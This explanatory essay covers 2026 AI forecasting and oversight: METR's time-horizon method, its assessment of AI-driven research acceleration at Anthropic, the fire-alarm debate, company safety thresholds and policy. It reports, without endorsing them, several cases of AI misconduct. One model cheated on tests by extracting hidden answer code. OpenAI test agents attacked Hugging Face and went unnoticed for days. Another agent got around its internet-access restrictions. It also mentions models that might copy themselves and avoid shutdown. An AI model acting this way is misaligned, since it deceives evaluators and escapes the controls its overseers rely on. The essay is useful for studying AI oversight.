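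The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Both groups thought powerful AI would very probably arrive by 2100 and disagreed much more about what would happen afterwards, so better evidence about dates would leave most of that disagreement in place.

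For the second study, the researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their view of the danger. They arranged the answers in conditional trees, where each branch shows what a person would expect if an earlier event happened. This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, given each possible answer. The questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

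The study had only eight participants, and they were predicting how they would react to news they had not seen. But it suggests that the questions forecasters discuss most are a poor guide to what would change their minds. In 2026 METR did produce a result that led many people to change their predicted dates for AGI, though it was about the speed of AI research rather than models that copy themselves.

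### How a time horizon works

METR was already known for its chart of time horizons, which it designed to solve a problem with ordinary tests. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, researchers have to write a harder one, and nobody can compare its scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR put models from six years on one scale:

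1. Collect tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest were 66 pieces of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest included AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
2. Measure how long skilled people take to do each task.
3. Give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to its results, which usually get worse as tasks get longer.
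4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's 50% time horizon.

Nearly all the tasks in METR's study involve software and have a clear standard of success, so a model with a three-hour horizon can't necessarily do every three-hour job. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the study provided little evidence about AGI, although many people had read it as a forecast of AGI within five years.

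METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. By this year, the estimate was closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so rapidly. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company can increase its spending on this training tenfold while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large share.

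The method works only if a model fails at some of the longer tasks. If it solves almost all of them, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task, and the estimated crossing point depends more on the curve's assumed shape than on the results. In May, METR warned that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable for this reason. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because timing a month-long task requires paying a skilled person for a month.

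Cheating is a second problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gives a much shorter time horizon than counting them as successes, so METR had no dependable figure.

By September, METR was relying on other evidence. It used five tasks to judge how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results and adds longer, more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon chart. METR had to estimate how long people would take on some of these tasks.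 The chart still shows that models have improved a great deal, but its latest points are less reliable than the earlier ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to examine from inside a company whether its progress has sped up. METR did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with what it called unprecedented access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They worked from records and did not try the unreleased models themselves.

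Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Gan's calculations about slowing a company down depend on that division, so leaving out the check was a serious omission for anyone designing rules.

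The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| What METR considered | Speed after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
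| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence, in METR's judgement | About 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows only for errors in each model's score, not for the choice of models or for different assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is spread. Changing the assumptions about difficulty gives the range from 1.1, at which Anthropic would hardly have sped up at all, to 2.9. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

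According to thezvi, newer unreleased models also raised an earlier estimate in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. The models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, and someone who looks only at public releases will miss part of that change.

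METR offered two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models might be less tuned to tests than its rivals', so the tests understate their abilities. If the first explanation is right, some of the doubling is Anthropic catching up after a slow start.

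OpenAI's figures give some support to that explanation. The Russian technology site ixbt.com (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. Epoch AI's rate for the whole field since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's is only about 17% higher. The two periods overlap, which would hide part of any recent acceleration, but a general doubling should still have produced a larger difference.

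### How much of it is due to AI

A company's progress can speed up even if AI does none of the research. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute more quickly. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

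The interviews show how AI might speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is weaker against hiring than against a single breakthrough, because a company can keep recruiting.

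Staff opinions are weaker evidence. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected to another set of results because readers did not know the question or how long people had spent answering it.

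OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. That implies 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This figure still rests on opinion, but it is much closer to METR's estimate than a factor of twelve is.

### What outsiders can check

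METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing, such as details of bottlenecks and the rate of improvement in algorithms, but not what that evidence showed. It admitted that readers must now rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

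Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

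Anthropic's earlier statements show why outside access matters. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for a doubling. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

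How far METR's result should move someone depends on how likely METR was to find a doubling if little had changed. If that chance was 20%, against 80% if AI was driving a large acceleration, a person who started at 30% should move to 63%, as in the first example. A more suspicious reader might think that a slow early period and the choice of tests could have produced the same finding half the time even if little had changed. The result is then only 1.6 times as likely on the fast view, and she should move to about 41%. She can't see the missing evidence that might help her judge which estimate is closer.

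She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR's assessment, so their new dates don't independently confirm it. If she treated one result that quadruples her odds as three independent results, her probability would rise from 30% to 96%.

The assessment was most informative for people who had expected a different result. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz changed his dates only slightly because he had already expected a similar result.

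### Whether faster research leads to still faster research

A doubling is compatible with very different dates for AGI, depending on what happens next. If better AI makes research 10% faster, and each later improvement adds a speed-up half as large as the one before, the gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%. If each gain is instead at least as large as the one before, the total keeps growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. Researchers call this process a feedback loop, and the fast view depends on the loop being strong.

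METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, which does not show how strong the feedback loop is. Two companies could both have doubled their speed, with one starting to level off and the other starting to accelerate. Telling them apart requires measuring their speed again later and ruling out extra chips or staff as the cause of any change.

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up may limit progress, which could explain the difference between twelvefold productivity and twofold progress. Suppose AI makes 55% of the research process twelve times as fast and does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for training runs to finish. Work that used to take 100 days then takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, the work would still take 45 days, so progress could be at most 2.2 times as fast as before.

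Kokotajlo and others who expect a software-only singularity would answer that the 45 days will shrink too, because AI might choose better experiments, so researchers would need fewer. The argument depends on the parts of research that are slowest today, and staff surveys provide little evidence about those.

METR had reasons to doubt a large acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and progress depends on computing, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace. After seeing the data, METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or training data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the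 most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that it might soon.

### Work that nobody can score automatically

Progress on tests may not carry over to work where answers are hard to check. METR's November tasks included designing new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason, because a model can't easily learn from its successes when it takes a year to find out whether a new research direction works.

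Real work inside AI companies is a further test. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, the company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents do much worse on real tasks than METR's tests would suggest. In April, leading models had already reached a time horizon of three hours at 80% success, but six months later OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half the real tasks of about that length. Naam bases much of his case on this gap, which he says is growing. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew far more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend implies.

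The same figures also show fast improvement. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete around one time in four more than doubled in seven months. The two findings are compatible, because agents can become much better at tasks they sometimes manage without becoming very reliable at any of them. A researcher who can quickly spot failures gains a lot from this kind of progress, but AI would need to be very reliable to run research without people.

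OpenAI warns that the figures depend on what its staff ask the agents to do. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the figures will understate the improvement. Success also varies with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

According to ixbt.com, OpenAI's specialists said that humans had come up with most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

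Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. The two disagree less than they seem to, since Anthropic could be improving twice as fast on tests while AI remains unreliable in everyday research at OpenAI and Google. But they do disagree about the future. If judgement improves shortly after test scores do, METR's result is an early sign of what is coming. But test scores could rise for years without bringing AGI much closer if judgement depends on something that present training doesn't supply.

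### What spending and adoption reveal

Customers pay for AI to do a wider range of work than any test covers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. This acceleration could simply reflect a change in each company's share of revenue. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company grows faster than before. If Anthropic can still grow tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue, the industry as a whole will have sped up.

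Slow adoption of AI by firms that don't develop it is only weak evidence that AGI will arrive late. AI has not yet had a large effect on output or employment. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s would have predicted this, but so would many people who expect it soon, because in their scenarios AI automates research inside a few companies before it changes work at most other firms. Since the observation is almost equally likely on both views, it should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

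Adoption could become more informative later. If AI seems able to do most office work at low cost but firms still don't use it after several years, either regulation and habit are very strong or the AI is less able than its test scores suggest. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by looking at new firms, which have no old systems or staff to work around.

### Observations that would separate the two views

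The two views make different predictions about unscored work and repeated measurements, so results there would be the most informative. Several predictions can already be stated. If progress follows the kind of curve that test scores do, another gain like the one OpenAI measured between March and October would raise its agents' success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks from 35% to about two-thirds by May 2027. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

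Companies could make comparison easier by publishing how the perplexity of their models has improved during the first stage of training. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has done this and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, much like the loss in scaling laws. The published figures would show whether progress at that stage is speeding up, but not which new abilities a given improvement brings.

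The dates in the table assume that METR and the companies go on publishing comparable figures.

| Observation | On the fast view | On the slow view | When the result could be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of Anthropic's models on its index | Stays at about twice the old rate or rises further | Falls back towards the old rate | Mid-2027, after several more models |
| The same for all developers | Rises from 1.4 times towards 2 | Stays near 1.4 or falls | During 2027 |
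| OpenAI's agents on real tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Two-thirds or more succeed | Fewer than half succeed | May 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | More than half | Well below half | Mid-2027 |
| Evaluations designed by AI | METR's staff find some of them useful | They still find few or none useful | METR's updates in 2027 |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizons | Four months or less | Back towards seven months | End of 2027, if the new tasks are hard enough |
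| Perplexity in the first stage of training | Improves faster each year | Improves at a steady or slowing rate | When other companies publish theirs |
| Anthropic's revenue once it earns most of the industry's total | Still grows about tenfold a year | Growth slows towards OpenAI's earlier rate | A year after it reaches that share |

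## Whether warnings come, and are acted on, in time

Most of the results that could separate the fast view from the slow one are due in 2027. Waiting for them is safe only if they leave enough time to respond, which depends partly on how early warning signs appear and how long people argue about them. Suppose AGI would arrive 30 months after a warning sign first appears in a company's models. If testers take four months to detect the sign and a government takes another six to agree on a response, 20 months remain. That is enough time to introduce reporting and audit duties, which takes a year, but not to prepare for a pause, which takes two. To be ready to pause, the government would need a sign that appears at least 34 months before AGI.

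### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no sign short of AGI itself would end the argument. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the chance of all three failing to do so would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%.

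Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for going. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI, because people would always be able to dispute what a sign meant.

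Yudkowsky's historical examples are flight and nuclear fission. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. People outside those projects knew even less, and some eminent thinkers were still calling flight impossible four years after the Wrights had done it. Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" often means only that the speaker can't see how to build the invention, and that this feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

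Two surprises can't show how often inventors are surprised, and AI's pioneers made the opposite mistake when they expected success within twenty years. Fission also shows that people can act even when experts disagree. Leo Szilard warned the American government in the same year that Fermi doubted a chain reaction would work, and even Fermi gave it a one in ten chance.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a simpler model of why a warning might never come. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game. If AGI depends on an idea that has the same small chance of turning up each year, nothing will look different in the year before somebody has it. AI as a whole isn't like this, because models visibly improve, but any part of it that depends on missing ideas might be.

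Yudkowsky also doubted that people who were confident of a distant date had thought about it much. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60% on these puzzles. Within months a new program had reached about 70%, and in 2019 others reached about 90%.

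He concluded that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long, because next year's signs will be as open to dispute as this year's. In the early days of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often said the same thing a year later. He suggested that anyone who feels too uncertain to support a policy imagine that everyone on Earth shares their probabilities for AGI and agrees that those probabilities justify the policy. If the hesitation disappears, it came from worry about what other people would think, not from uncertainty about the date.

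### Replies to the argument

Katja Grace, in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), doubted that so much follows from the lack of an alarm. People deal with many dangers that have none, because evidence accumulates and they talk about it. She also questioned whether embarrassment explains the experiment's result. A student who sees two calm people may conclude that they know the smoke is harmless. On either explanation, it would help people to know what others privately believe, which they can learn from surveys and public statements long before AGI arrives.

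Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, expected recognisable early signs. In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020), he compared them to the canaries that miners carried to detect gas, and thought they would leave ample time to design off-switches and agree on limits. Six years later, the record is mixed:

| Etzioni's sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
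| AI formulates learning problems by itself, a job that people did in 2020 | Partly. AI does much of the work in AI research, but METR found that at Anthropic it mainly assists people |
| Fully self-driving cars | Largely. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain areas |
| AI doctors | Not yet. Models answer medical questions well, but human doctors still decide nearly all treatment |

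Neither of the two signs that have begun to appear has a clear start date. Driverless taxis spread from city to city over several years, and people still disagree about what they imply for AGI. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction better than Etzioni's, though the signs may still be useful to someone who is paying attention.

An ordinary event can also falsely reassure people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its faults and modest improvements persuaded many people that AI progress was ending. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that the world might be in the "best case scenario for AI". Yet Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that the model's time horizon was exactly on METR's existing trend. OpenAI had raised expectations by giving the model a name people associated with big advances, and the disappointment influenced opinion more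 than METR's measurement did.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers observed that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood. They don't have to debate what to do, because the response was decided in advance. Several AI companies have tried to prepare for dangerous models in the same way.

### Promises tied to a trigger

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described these policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a stated ability, and to delay the model's release or further development if those safeguards are missing. For example, if a model could guide an untrained person through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model.

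People who disagree about dates can still agree on such a promise. Someone who expects the ability in 2050 gives up little by making the promise, and someone who expects it next year gets protection. The promise also lets companies put off the most burdensome safeguards until they are needed. But if a safeguard takes two years to build, the company has to start work before the trigger, while the danger is still in doubt.

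According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's AI research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

Anthropic can only estimate whether its speed has doubled. Suppose its estimates have about as much error as METR's main figure, going by the error METR reported. If Anthropic acts as soon as it can no longer rule out a doubling with 95% confidence, it will act when the estimate reaches a factor of about 1.5. If it waits until it is 95% sure of a doubling, it will act at about 2.6. A threshold that doesn't state how sure the company must be therefore leaves it a great deal of freedom over when to act.

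Companies can also change the wording of a threshold. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August report on the dangers of its models replaced some simple definitions with more detailed ones. It expects companies to modify a threshold once they have technically crossed it. When a company rewrites a rule just as its models approach the limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is clarifying the rule or avoiding it.

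Measurements also tend to come late. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low.

METR's own tests had a similar problem. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a company had promised to act at a time horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had reached it.

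Companies can also fail to notice problems. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. It then revised its past rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A clear trigger and a prompt measurement don't help if the company withdraws its promise to act on them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 a new version of its policy dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The danger from less careful rivals is a serious argument for the change, but in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the exception could apply to all of them.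 A company can easily make such a promise while the trigger is distant, but will find it hardest to keep when AGI is near and competition is fiercest. A law would be more durable because it would also bind the company's domestic rivals.

### Anthropic's threshold in practice

Anthropic's August report, its second, covered February to July and estimated that the company's research had sped up by less than a factor of two. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company adopted, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

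In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

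Almost four months passed between 15 July and that announcement. If the July models had crossed the line and the company was moving at twice its old speed, it made progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months before saying so. That delay is uncomfortably long compared with the 18 months of full-speed development in Gan's scenario.

METR's agreement that the risk was low matters because an early-warning threshold is meant to come before the danger. If Anthropic did cross it in July, it lost preparation time. The threshold was also useful because it gave METR a definite claim to check and made the disagreement public. A company with no such policy could have passed the same point without giving outsiders any grounds to ask about it.

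But METR was there by invitation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that outside evaluators get only the access that company policies allow, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. That should help outsiders notice changes sooner, though Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic has also promised its own report on where it stands against its policy and what new safety and security steps it is taking, according to ETV Bharat.

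### The warnings of 2026

The American government showed in June that it could act on a warning within days. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon reportedly found a way around its safeguards that let the model be used to search for software weaknesses. On 12 June the government barred anyone who was not an American citizen from using it. Anthropic had no way to tell who was a citizen, so it cut off everybody until 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the source for this account, Anthropic considered the workaround narrow and no more helpful to attackers than other public models.

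So officials sometimes act before everyone agrees. But this case was unusually easy because they already had agencies that deal with cyberattacks, the worry concerned one product, and they could lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the fault. They have no comparable routine for responding to a warning that AI research is speeding up.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took several days to realise they were loose. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* says the damage appears to have been limited. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the attack a "warning shot" and urged the government to act before a disaster. thezvi's *AI #178* called it a fire alarm in its headline.

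Partly in response, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1*, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign but spoke in Washington about the need to pace development. The letter asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier to sign.

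Yudkowsky did not expect people to speak so openly about AGI. In 2017 he thought that the heads of major research groups would still dismiss fears about it when it was almost complete, and that people might not feel free to say it was ten years away until very near the end. Ten years is now a fairly sceptical estimate. Either AGI is very close, or he underestimated how freely people would talk about it.

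On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. A year earlier, few people would have expected such support from three of Anthropic's main competitors, but each could give it without committing to a particular limit.

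OpenAI stopped some of its own work. Axios reported that in August the company announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. These decisions show that a company can respond quickly when its own systems misbehave. But OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when it would be safe to resume. By November, its staff were already discussing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

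The government went no further than voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord can't be enforced in court. Trump refused to slow AI after very public warnings, so a lack of warning can't explain his refusal. He may have seen less danger in AI than the people who gave the warnings did, or more danger in falling behind other countries.

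METR's assessment in November reached people whom the July attack had not. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", and Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. According to Mother Jones, some former sceptics also partly changed their minds. But METR published the assessment in a week when congressional elections filled the news. Even most researchers who fear extreme risks still thought a catastrophe was more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

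thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* complains that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. That could be the smoke-filled room again, with people waiting for a respectable outsider to speak first. There is also a less embarrassing explanation, which is that an outside estimate is better evidence than the word of a company about to sell shares.

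### How much evidence to ask for

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written by scientists led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" that governments face. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared, or make some harms impossible to prevent.

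Collecting the evidence takes time as well. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an early update. Since the start of the year, the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to about 25%, and one study's estimate of the time horizon from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. A government that relied on an annual report could have been reading figures several months out of date.

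Researchers disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should rest on scientific evidence, including evidence of how much AI adds to the risk from what people can already do without it. They want governments to help produce that evidence by requiring companies to be more open and protecting outside researchers who test the companies' models. Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed that governments work out in advance which policies they would adopt under which conditions, much as Karnofsky suggested for companies.

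Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for never acting. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The available evidence on AI is also skewed, because companies control much of it and influence which questions researchers study. Casper and his coauthors recommend starting with rules designed to produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and allow independent audits.

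Both groups therefore favour more disclosure, and they disagree mainly about what to do before it produces clear results. If officials treat thin evidence as a reason to wait, companies benefit from keeping it thin. Public evidence can end up thin even when a company has a respectable motive for withholding information. After Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment, for example, a critic could fairly object that the public report "is missing too much".

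The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report from Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. Legislators could then read the missing evidence without it becoming a guide for competitors, provided nobody leaked it. But they would learn about only one company at one moment, and an early warning depends on regular reports from all the companies.

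The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced last summer, would require such reports. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes its main provisions. Companies would have to publish safety plans, disclose incidents and report the risks of models they use internally, and the government could order an emergency shutdown. The bill would not require companies to reduce the risk of catastrophe below any particular level. It would also leave enforcement to a single official in the Department of Commerce. If that official ignored a warning, the states could not step in, because the bill would permanently override their laws on the subject.
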